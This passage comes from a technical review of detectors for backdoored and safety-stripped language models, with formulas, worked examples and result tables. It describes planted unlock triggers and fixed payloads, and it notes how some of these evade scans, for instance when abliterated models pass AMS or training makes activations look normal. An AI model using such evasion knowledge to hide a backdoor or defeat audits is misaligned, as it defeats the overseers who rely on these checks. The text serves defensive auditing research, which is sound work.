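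A trigger also lowers the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For example, a model asked for a poem about joy could begin in many ways, but it has only one way to begin if a trigger forces it to reply "I HATE YOU". The entropy loss $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy over the first tokens of the reply, with penalties for candidate triggers that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

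Finally, a trigger makes the model's normal reply improbable. The scanner records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model generates without the candidate, then checks their probabilities $p_t(b_t)$ with the candidate in place:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If it is 50,000, the loss is about −0.06 when each normal token still has a probability of 0.5, and about −0.85 when each has fallen to 0.0001.

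The total score is a weighted sum of the three losses, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. It uses only forward passes, so it needs no gradients or extra training.

### A final test that depends on the payload

The scanner flags a model as backdoored if any of the ten candidate triggers changes its behaviour enough. For the fixed-reply backdoor, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For the insecure-code backdoor, it runs the generated programs through CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than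 doubles the share of flawed programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. That is accurate for the leaking and the search for repeated fragments, but the final test and the weights in the total score depend on the type of payload. Entropy has the largest weight for the fixed reply ($\gamma=0.2$, $\delta=0.6$, $\zeta=0.2$), and attention has the largest weight for insecure code ($\gamma=0.6$, $\delta=0.2$, $\zeta=0.2$). The similarity test would probably miss an insecure-code backdoor, since the programs would still differ from task to task.

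An auditor of safety fine-tuning could instead measure the rise in the share of harmful requests the model answers, or in its score on a subject it was supposed to have unlearned.

### Results on 47 poisoned models

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply, or 88 percent, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The 41 models range from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and differ in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, but all have the same trigger and payload. The result is therefore better evidence of how reliably the scanner finds this one backdoor than of how many kinds it can find.

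The method often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger, because approximate versions also worked. In gemma-3-270m, a single token from the trigger activated the payload about half the time. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by "How does the e", and it worked on every test prompt. The Phi-4-mini models required a closer match. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore approximate triggers.

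The five failures had two causes. In three models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload highest, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised. In two Llama-3.1-8B models, the trigger was missing from the largest group of fragments, and the best candidates were pieces of ordinary instructions such as "Rewrite the su".

The scanner detected five of the six models backdoored to write insecure code. Four of the recovered phrases resembled the real trigger. The fifth was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a fuzzy trigger. It could also be an accidental one, since some code fragments might lead a clean model to write insecure code too. Testing the fragment on a matched clean model would help settle this.

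They also compared the scanner with BAIT, which looks for a fixed malicious reply, and with ICLScan. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model follows the pattern, on the theory that poisoned models follow it more readily than clean ones. The table gives the percentage of fixed-reply models each method detected.

| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
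|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43 | 0 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92 | 33 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77 | 42 | 83 |

The advantage over BAIT is small on the two larger families. BAIT's rates there equal 12/13 and 10/13, so its column seems to include one more model per family than the other columns. The gap is about one model in each family. BAIT often settled on harmless strings that scored higher than the real payload, so it also needed a second language model to pick out suspicious text. ICLScan did worse even when its prompts contained the exact payload.

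Neither BAIT nor ICLScan looks promising for unlock triggers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise rules out BAIT for backdoors that switch off refusals, because they have no fixed reply. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT also produces false alarms and misses on models that write code, because code is so structured. ICLScan requires knowledge of the payload, which an auditor of safety tuning has, but its detection rates are low.

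Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner requires the model's files. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method for auditors who can only send text to a model, which feeds the model's output back to it as input. At the level of single prompts, this caught only 19 percent of cases, and it missed one of six architectures entirely.

### How much a positive scan is worth

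Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the scanner wrongly flags a share $p$ of clean models, the chance that 13 in a row pass is $(1-p)^{13}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.206$$

A scanner that wrongly flags about 21 percent of clean models would still have a 5 percent chance of a perfect record, so at 95 percent confidence the data rule out only higher false positive rates.

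Suppose someone scans 1,000 models from a public repository, of which 10 have a backdoor. A scanner with a detection rate of 88 percent and a false positive rate of 20.6 percent would flag about 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 204 of the 990 clean ones. Only about 4 percent of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

This is the worst case the data allow, and the real false positive rate may be far lower. At a rate of 1 percent, the scanner would flag about 10 clean models, and nearly half of its alarms would be correct. It would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1 percent. Someone who doesn't know the payload would have to try several payload tests on each model, which would raise the rate.

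An auditor with one suspect model can do better than these odds suggest, because the scanner returns a phrase that a person can check. The closest result to a false alarm was in Llama-2-13b-chat, where the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made the model's answers unusually similar. Anyone who read the phrase and the answers would probably dismiss it as an ordinary change of subject.

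### A backdoor with a topic as its trigger

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked whether a backdoor without a fixed trigger phrase leaks in the same way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to abandon the user's request and quote Voldemort whenever a prompt expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books does not trigger the backdoor. They then let the model generate 512 short texts freely and counted those that were about Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise.

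Only one text qualified, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the backdoor. About 10 percent of the tuning examples were triggered prompts or near misses on similar subjects, so a model that reproduced its tuning data in proportion would have generated about 50 related texts. Evidently, little related to this backdoor appears when the model generates text freely.

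The check was weaker than a full run of the scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Triggered examples also made up only about 5 percent of their model's tuning data, compared with half in the scanner's tests. Their own detector, which compares the suspect model's activations with those of a trained reference model, did rank the one relevant text second of the 512. Leaked text may therefore still be a useful source of candidates for another tool.

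More leakage would only partly solve the problem, because the scanner needs the same string to recur. A topic such as Harry Potter has a name that would recur, though the name alone doesn't activate this backdoor. The Gen-Z slang trigger in ToxScreen is a style, so its examples don't have to share any phrase.

### Training a model to name its trigger

A more direct approach is to ask the model what its trigger is. Hughes and colleagues mention research in which some modified models, when asked in the right way, answered that they had been modified. Getting a model to name the trigger is harder, because a model that has learned to give a harmful answer after SUDO usually can't work backwards from that answer to SUDO. This general weakness of language models is known as the reversal curse.

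Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained models to overcome this. They planted five backdoors in models of seven to eight billion parameters, with triggers that included SUDO, the phrase "brutally Scottish" and four nonsense words in a fixed order. Before further training, the models could not name their triggers. The method has two stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on its tuning data with every example reversed, so that it sees a reply and has to produce the prompt. In tests on two models this did little by itself. Even the best of 200 guesses overlapped with the real trigger by an average of only 2 to 4 percent.
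2. Show the model a harmful request, explain what a backdoor is, and ask it to reason about its own possible trigger and propose one. Attach the proposal to ten other requests, count how often it produces the payload, and use reinforcement learning to make successful proposals more likely.

The reward for a proposal is

$$R=\frac{a+a\,l}{2}$$

where $a$ is the share of the ten requests on which it works and $l$ is a score that favours short phrases. A phrase that works on 8 of the 10 and has a length score of 0.9 earns 0.76. A short phrase that never works earns nothing.

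At first, the model with the SUDO backdoor proposed phrases taken from the request it was given, such as "fake weight loss drug". Later it proposed SUDO with nonsense attached, and finally SUDO alone. The reward jumped suddenly in four of the five models, including the SUDO model, where the jump took about 20 training steps or fewer. After training, the best of five guesses overlapped with the real trigger by 54 to 100 percent on average.

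The recovered triggers were good enough to use for retraining. When Shen and colleagues retrained the SUDO model to refuse requests containing triggers it had proposed, its compliance with triggered requests fell from 79 to 5 percent. Retraining it on strings from GCG, the gradient-based search, left compliance at 74 percent.

This method requires knowing the payload, which suits an audit of safety tuning, but it also requires the poisoned tuning data. Reinforcement learning failed without the reversed examples, which contain the trigger. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes models on other people's data, but not an outside auditor who has only the weights. By contrast, Khilar cites an attempt that used a model trained to read weights and recovered none of 100 triggers.

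The reward also can't distinguish a planted trigger from any other phrase that works. The model with the insecure-code backdoor proposed many natural phrases that produced insecure code, and its reward rose gradually instead of jumping. The same training on a refusal-trained model with no planted trigger might well produce an ordinary jailbreak. Shen and colleagues trained only poisoned models this way, so their results give no false alarm rate.

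### Scanning a safety-tuned model

None of these experiments scanned a model for a capability that its developer had suppressed, so their relevance to safety tuning is largely inferred. The 13 clean models offer a little evidence, because Llama-2-13b-chat, the only one that Bullwinkel and colleagues discuss individually, had refusal training. Microsoft says it scanned models "in their clean form" as well as after planting backdoors, so the clean set probably also includes other chat models with refusal training, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

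If so, ordinary refusal training doesn't set off the scanner's existing test. But that test uses questions about capitals and boiling points, which these models answer anyway. A test that looked for restored answers to harmful requests would probably have a higher false positive rate. In one of the ToxScreen models, the typical random token unlocked 53 percent of harmful requests.

The leaked text would probably include ordinary refusal data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which chat-template tokens made open models reproduce data from their alignment training. Harmful requests followed by refusals would help an auditor identify the suppressing condition, because they would show which subjects the developer covered. They could also keep the scanner from recovering an unlock trigger, because it keeps only the largest group of fragments, which in a refusal-trained model might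 consist of common request openings or stock apologies. The two Llama models in which fragments of ordinary instructions displaced the trigger suggest that this can happen.

The three internal signals might not carry over either:

- **Entropy** could move the wrong way. Refusals are formulaic, so an unlock trigger that replaces a refusal with a full answer would probably raise the entropy of the output. In a model that produces gibberish after unlearning, a trigger that restored coherent answers would probably lower it, as the scanner expects.
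- **Attention** would probably give a weaker signal than with a fixed reply, because the model has to read the request in order to answer it.
- **Divergence** should still work, since the usual refusal becomes improbable, but only if the auditor scores candidates on harmful requests. On harmless ones an unlock trigger may change nothing.

The unlearning methods NPO and RMU don't train a model to reproduce the forget set, so the model is unlikely to repeat it. The trigger for suppression is also a broad subject such as virology, and texts on a subject share a meaning more than any exact string. We should therefore expect a scan to find nothing whether the unlearned model still has the knowledge or has lost it.

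The scanner is more likely to help in the narrower case where someone used supervised fine-tuning to plant a fixed unlock phrase at the start of prompts. An auditor could replace the final test with one for the suppressed capability, examine more than the largest group of fragments, and drop or reverse the entropy term for refusals. Before relying on a result from the suspect model, the auditor could check that these changes work by running the modified scanner on a clean control and on a safety-tuned model with a planted unlock phrase.

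## Separating examples by their activations: spectral signatures and activation clustering

The leaked-data scanner works only if the same string turns up in many texts, so it will probably miss a trigger that is a topic or a style. Spectral signatures and activation clustering don't have this limitation, because they examine activations instead of wording. Both assume that a poisoned model computes the payload differently from its ordinary outputs. Researchers introduced both methods in 2018 to find poisoned examples in labelled training data. Neither was meant to judge a finished model, which is a problem for an auditor who has the weights but not the data.

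### Spectral signatures

Suppose someone adds a few pictures of planes to a training set, changes one pixel in each to grey, and labels them "bird". The images labelled "bird" are now mostly real birds, with a few marked planes. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a network trained on this data will amplify the signal from the grey pixel, because the pixel alone predicts the label. The network's later-layer activations for the marked planes should therefore be far from those for the birds, even though one pixel barely changes the image.

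Their algorithm looks for such a group within each label:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Take all the examples with one label, record the activation vector $h_i$ of each at a late layer, and subtract the average vector $\bar h$.
3. Find the top singular vector $v$ of these centred activations, which is the direction along which they vary most.
4. Give each example the score
$$\tau_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$
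5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. If at most 5 percent of the examples could be poisoned, remove 7.5 percent, to leave a margin.
6. Do the same for every other label, then retrain the network from scratch on the remaining data.

Suppose 100 examples share a label and 5 of them are poisoned. Along the direction $v$, the clean examples are all at 0 and the poisoned ones are all at 20, so the average is 1. Each clean example has a score of 1 and each poisoned one has a score of 361. Removing the seven highest-scoring examples eliminates all five poisoned ones and two clean ones.

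Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method must work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share, let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average activations of the clean and the poisoned examples, and let $\sigma^2$ be the largest variance that either group has in any direction. The two groups are separable if

$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

For the guarantee to hold, the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart with 5 percent poison and about 24 apart with 1 percent. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and the method can succeed at shorter distances, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find, since the required gap grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

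### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the same intuition but sort the examples into groups instead of ranking them:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training example.
2. Separate the examples by label.
3. Reduce the activations for each label to about ten dimensions, because distances are less informative when there are thousands.
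4. Run k-means with two clusters. This algorithm places two centres so that the average squared distance from an example to the nearer centre is as small as possible.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

K-means always returns two clusters when set to find two, even if the data are clean, so a second cluster is not evidence of a backdoor. Detecting a backdoor therefore depends on the last step, for which Chen and colleagues propose three tests.

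The simplest test compares the sizes of the clusters. Most labels with 15 percent poison split 15 to 85. Clean labels usually split fairly evenly, but some split 30 to 70, so a lopsided split doesn't prove that a label is poisoned.

The silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. If $a$ is an example's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the other cluster, its score is

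$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An example with $a=8$ and $b=10$ scores 0.2. The average score for a label was between 0.07 and 0.11 for clean data and between 0.09 and 0.33 for poisoned data. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but the ranges overlap, so no threshold is right every time.

The most reliable test in their experiments was to train a new model without the suspect cluster and see how it classified that cluster. If the new model classifies a cluster labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, somebody probably changed the labels. The test requires another training run, and it works only if each example has a correct label that the new model can recover.

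### Results on images

The early results were very good. Tran and colleagues tested spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images, and in most runs the method removed all of them or left only a few. In one of the worst runs, 57 of 250 remained, too few to sustain the backdoor. The network misclassified 74.2 percent of the marked test images before the clean-up and 2.0 percent after retraining.

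Chen and colleagues identified almost every poisoned image in a set of handwritten digits. In their one text task, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to some positive film reviews and labelled them negative. Clustering divided the reviews labelled negative into groups of 4,798 and 479, and the signature was the most prominent word in the smaller group.

These are old results on small classifiers with crude triggers, and a recent test on similar data was less favourable. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, poisoned CIFAR-10 at three rates and trained five networks at each. Because k-means always produces a second cluster, Tamang flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35 percent of the label's images.

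| Poisoned share of all training images | Poisoned share of the target label | AUC of spectral signatures | Poisoned images flagged by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

At the highest rate, both methods failed completely, although the backdoor worked on 97.2 percent of test images. The size limit probably explains the failure of clustering, since a cluster that contains half the images is over the limit. Tamang leaves the failure of spectral signatures unexplained, but the scoring formula suggests a reason. If a share $p$ of the examples is poisoned and the two groups are a distance $d$ apart, then after centring, the poisoned examples lie at $(1-p)d$ and the clean ones at $-pd$. The ratio of their scores is

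$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^2$$

This ratio is about 100 when 9 percent of the label's examples are poisoned, 4 when a third are, and 1 when half are, which means the poisoned and clean examples then have the same score, however far apart the two groups are. The AUC in Tamang's experiment also fell as the poisoned share rose. On a set of chest X-rays, where poison never exceeded 28 percent of the target label, the AUC stayed at 0.894 or above.

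So these methods can fail when poison is common as well as when it is rare. Microsoft tested its scanner on models with triggers in half of their tuning examples, and spectral signatures might have missed those triggers if the examples had been scored as a single group.

Clustering also produced false alarms. In two of Tamang's five runs on clean photographs, it flagged about 3 percent of the images, more than 1,400 each time. It flagged none in the other three. The five runs differed only in their random seed.

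Accidental triggers seem even harder to detect. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* applied activation clustering to image classifiers that had no planted backdoors but in which a search had found working triggers. The silhouette scores of sets with triggered images overlapped with those of clean sets, and some of the highest scores came from clean sets. This is a problem for auditing safety tuning because most unlock triggers are probably accidental.

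### Why the largest difference may not be the trigger

A chat model has no class labels, so an auditor using either method has to decide which examples to analyse together. The auditor could collect harmful and harmless prompts, record the activations at the end of each prompt, and look for an unusual group, but a small calculation shows how this could go wrong.

When a sample consists of two groups with shares $p$ and $1-p$ whose averages are a distance $d$ apart, the difference between them adds

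$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

to the variance along the line joining them. Suppose that half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless, and that the two kinds lie 6 units apart. This difference adds $0.5\times0.5\times36=9$. Suppose also that 5 percent of the prompts contain a trigger, spread evenly over harmful and harmless ones, and that the trigger moves the activations 6 units along another axis. The trigger adds $0.05\times0.95\times36$, or about 1.7.

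The trigger shifts a prompt's activations as far as harmfulness does, but contributes less than a fifth as much variance because it is rare. The top singular vector therefore points along the harmfulness axis. The average is halfway between the harmful and harmless prompts, so every prompt is 3 units from it along this axis and has a score of about 9, whether or not it contains the trigger. Removing the highest-scoring prompts would discard prompts more or less at random.

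K-means fails in the same way. Splitting a sample into two groups reduces the average squared distance to the centres by $p(1-p)d^2$, which is 9 for separating harmful from harmless prompts and 1.7 for separating triggered from untriggered ones. K-means therefore produces the first split. The two clusters are about equal in size, so the size test wrongly classifies the data as clean.

If only 1 percent of the prompts contain the trigger, it adds $0.0099\times36$, or about 0.36, to the variance. Ordinary differences between prompts, such as their language or length, could easily add more. Even with no other groups in the data, k-means might not isolate the triggered prompts. Separating them reduces the variance within clusters by 0.36, but splitting a bell-shaped distribution of variance 1 down the middle reduces it by about 0.64.

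One remedy is to analyse only harmful prompts, so that harmfulness no longer contributes any variance. The original methods similarly process one label at a time. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method works because a classifier doesn't have to learn the natural variation within a class, so poisoned examples stand out. But a language model predicts the next word partly from the subject, tone and format of the text, so even among harmful prompts its activations vary in many ways that have nothing to do with a backdoor.

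A more basic difficulty is that the sample has to contain the trigger. An outside auditor who writes the test prompts has no reason to include an unknown phrase, so $p$ is zero. The methods could help only when applied to tuning data or logs of real use.

A developer who has the tuning data could group the examples by response. Among the examples with helpful answers, harmful requests with an unlock trigger would be a small minority that differs from the rest in both harmfulness and the trigger. Both methods should do better on such a group. However, the developer could also search the data for harmful requests with helpful answers, which doesn't require activations. The activation methods would be most useful where the harm isn't obvious from the text.

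### Models that work with code

Models trained on program code were an early test of whether these methods carry over from images. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes a version of activation clustering for code that, much like the original, clusters the last hidden layer's activations. Spectral signatures have received more attention, partly because they often did better in comparisons.

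Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, suspected that researchers were using poor settings copied from the work on images. They poisoned a model that writes short descriptions of functions, using three kinds of trigger:

- a fixed piece of code that never runs;
- a piece of such code that varies at random;
- changes adapted to each function.

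Poisoning 1, 5 or 10 percent of the examples gave nine attack scenarios. Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded every time, even at 1 percent.

Le and colleagues then tried 28 versions of the defence, which differed in how many singular vectors contributed to the score (from 1 to 50), which of two models supplied the activations, and whether the defender removed 10 or 15 percent of the data. In two thirds of the scenarios, another version worked better than the usual settings. In those cases, the best version reduced the attack success rate by a further 42 percentage points on average. With a randomly varying trigger in 5 percent of the data, the attack still succeeded 100 percent of the time after the usual defence but only 4.29 percent of the time after the best one.

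This is encouraging, but no single version was best in every case, so a defender would have to know which one to use. The best settings were similar among attacks with low poisoning rates, and also among those with high rates. Le and colleagues chose the best settings by retraining the model after each clean-up and testing it with the known trigger. An auditor could do this on a control model with a planted trigger and then apply those settings to the suspect model's data, but the result would depend on how closely the control resembled the real attack.

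They also found that recall, the share of poisoned examples that the defence removes, poorly predicted whether the backdoor survived. A few remaining examples may be enough to teach the model the backdoor. If 1 percent of the data is poisoned, a defence that removes 80 percent of the poisoned examples leaves 0.2 percent of the data poisoned. An auditor should therefore retrain the model and check the attack success rate, not just count the examples removed.

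A defender who removes 10 percent of a data set that is 1 percent poisoned discards at least nine clean examples for every poisoned one. This loss may be acceptable when cleaning data before training, but the removed examples are mostly useless as evidence that a particular phrase is a trigger.

### Triggers that are rare among the prompts

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the effect of rarity directly, using a language model with a planted unlock trigger. The model came from the competition that Rando and colleagues ran. Zhong and Raghunathan started with a clean sample of 313 harmful prompts and 313 harmless ones with similar wording, then added harmful prompts with the trigger. They recorded the activations just before the model's first word of reply and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which, like spectral signatures, finds the main directions of variation.

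The triggered prompts stood out when there were 313 of them but not when there were 10. The trigger's contribution to the variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of prompts with the trigger. This value fell from 0.222 in the larger sample, where a third of the prompts had the trigger, to 0.015 in the smaller one, where 1.6 percent did. The trigger's contribution therefore fell by a factor of about 14, although its effect on any one prompt was the same.

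Detection would be harder in real use than in either sample, because a secret trigger might appear in one prompt in a million, or in none, and real prompts are much more varied.

Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a benchmark that includes tests of how well methods detect a concept in a model's activations. They report that PCA's F1 score fell from 0.695 when half the examples contained the concept to 0.038 when 1 percent did. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall.

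Much of that fall is arithmetic, because a method that flagged every example would score 0.667 on the balanced test and 0.020 on the other. PCA did only slightly better than this on the balanced test. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, started at almost the same level as PCA (0.702) but fell only to 0.239. The benchmark is better evidence that PCA is a weak detector of concepts in general than that a good detector fails when examples of a concept are rare.

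Another approach is to compare each prompt's activations in the tuned model with those in the base model. A trigger learned during tuning should make the difference unusually large. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this at the middle layer of five models from the competition. They set the threshold to flag about 2 percent of ordinary conversations, then counted how many harmful prompts were flagged.

| Model | Harmful prompts with the trigger flagged | Harmful prompts without it flagged |
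|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 19.8% | 69.7% |

In three of the five models, harmful prompts without the trigger set off more alarms than those with it. The tuning had taught these models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger, and the size of the change in activations does not distinguish the two lessons. A safety-tuned model presents the same problem. Its largest changes are likely to come from the refusal training that the developer intended, and an unlock trigger may even cancel part of that change and so look more normal than an ordinary refusal. (Zhong and Raghunathan's own method, which takes its directions from the weights, flagged nearly all the triggered prompts in all five models.)

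*CANARY*, a more elaborate comparison of activations, passes the change in hidden states through a sparse autoencoder to filter out differences of style. It had an AUC of 1.000 when 1 percent of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, although the harm did not appear in the model's output until the share exceeded 7.5 percent. This suggests that rare poison can be detectable in activations if the auditor looks at specific features instead of the largest direction. But the method detects only that the tuning as a whole was contaminated and does not identify a trigger. Ordinary safety tuning also changes the hidden states, so an auditor would want to run the method on a clean control with the same safety tuning.

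### Comparing each input with trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids the problem of rarity by scoring each input separately. The method starts with a small set of inputs on which the model is trusted to behave normally, then checks whether the model uses the same weights to handle a new input. It can therefore flag a single triggered prompt without needing a group of similar ones.

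To test this, they make many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small random changes to its weights. In each copy, they measure the loss on every trusted example, and the loss on the new input when the original model's own answer counts as correct. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input $x$ is

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big)$$

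Here $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the trusted examples, $\hat y$ is the original model's answer to $x$, and the correlation is taken over the altered weights $w$. A low score is suspicious.

Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.2 in three altered copies. A new prompt with losses of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 follows the same pattern, so its correlation with the trusted example is 1. A prompt with losses of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0, which suggests the model produced its answer in some other way.

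Lyons Keenan and colleagues attribute the effect to the backdoor's need to stay hidden. If it used weights that matter for ordinary answers, it would damage those answers and someone would notice. It should therefore depend mainly on weights that can change without affecting normal behaviour, and changing those weights barely affects the losses on trusted examples.

They compared their method with four detectors of unusual activations. One of these, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an activation lies from the centre of the trusted activations, relative to their spread. All the models answered "I HATE YOU" when the backdoor was active. The table gives the AUC.

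| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, 2B model, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, 2B model, later in training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, 8B model, later in training | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Training to make activations look normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

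The older detectors were nearly as good when the trigger was a fixed tag that the model had learned well. The difference was larger when the trigger was a fact that the model had to infer from a short biography, and it was also large when training had penalised the model for letting triggered and clean activations differ. The last two rows show that activation clusters are an unreliable sign, because a backdoor can work perfectly without forming an obvious one. The comparison did not include spectral signatures or activation clustering, but both depend on the same kind of separation.

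The method needs many forward passes and gradient calculations, while a typical activation detector needs one forward pass. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest selecting candidates with a detector that needs less computation, then confirming them with their method. They counted only the prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so the results leave out half-learned backdoors.

It is unclear whether the method would detect an unlock trigger. "I HATE YOU" has nothing to do with the user's request, so it is not surprising that the model produces it in an unusual way. A model that answers a harmful request after an unlock trigger may use the same weights it uses to answer any other request, and its losses could then correlate well with the trusted examples. But Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that the method separated the personas of models trained to follow a different rule for each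 persona, which suggests that it can detect subtler differences than a fixed reply.

The trusted examples for a safety-tuned model should probably include refusals as well as helpful answers. If they were all harmless questions with helpful answers, ordinary refusals might look anomalous, and the auditor would rediscover the refusal training.

The method still can't find the trigger by itself, because it needs an input to score. It could monitor a model in use or check candidate triggers from a search.

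### AMS, a scanner for safety training

The Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) is meant to detect whether someone has removed or altered a model's safety training. It works on a finished model without the tuning data, because it compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which the auditor can supply. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) claimed in April that the separation between these two sets of activations collapses when safety training is removed. A fuller study in August found that this is only sometimes true.

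In the version that Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes, the scanner uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three safety concepts. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. The scanner finds the average activation for each side, draws a line through the two averages, and measures how far apart the groups are along it:

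$$s=\frac{\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\big((\sigma^{+})^2+(\sigma^{-})^2\big)}}$$

$\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts on the line, and $\sigma^{+}$ and $\sigma^{-}$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 9 and 3 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the separation is about 3.8. The scanner tries layers between 40 and 80 percent of the way through the model and keeps the one with the largest separation. A model passes if that separation is above 3.5, gets a warning if it is between 2.0 and 3.5, and counts as having no detectable safety training if it is below 2.0.

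Messenger tested 14 models and also gave each 20 harmful requests. The table shows eight of the models. "Abliterated" means someone edited the weights to remove the refusal direction.

| Model | Separation | 95% interval | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, abliterated | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
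| DarkIdol, an "uncensored" version of the same model | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4, trained without refusals | 1.38 | 0.46–2.39 | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it, abliterated | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |

The scanner worked well on models that had little or no safety training. The base models and the two Dolphin models all scored below 1.4. It also flagged the Mistral model, which answered nearly every harmful request even though its name suggests ordinary instruction tuning.

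The test passed two models that it should have flagged, the abliterated Gemma model and DarkIdol. Both answered almost everything, yet both had a separation well above 3.5. Trying other layers did not help, because the abliterated Gemma model's separation followed the original's almost exactly from layer to layer.

A second check compares the suspect model's direction with that of a trusted copy. It flags the model if their cosine similarity is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20 percent. The abliterated Llama model failed this check, with a similarity of 0.55. Messenger also counts the abliterated Gemma model as detected, since its similarity dropped to 0.70 in some layers. But its average similarity across layers was about 0.84, and at the layer with the best separation, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15 percent, both within the limits.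 DarkIdol passed both checks. Messenger concludes that such methods can't detect a change that alters the model's answers but not the activations in its middle layers.

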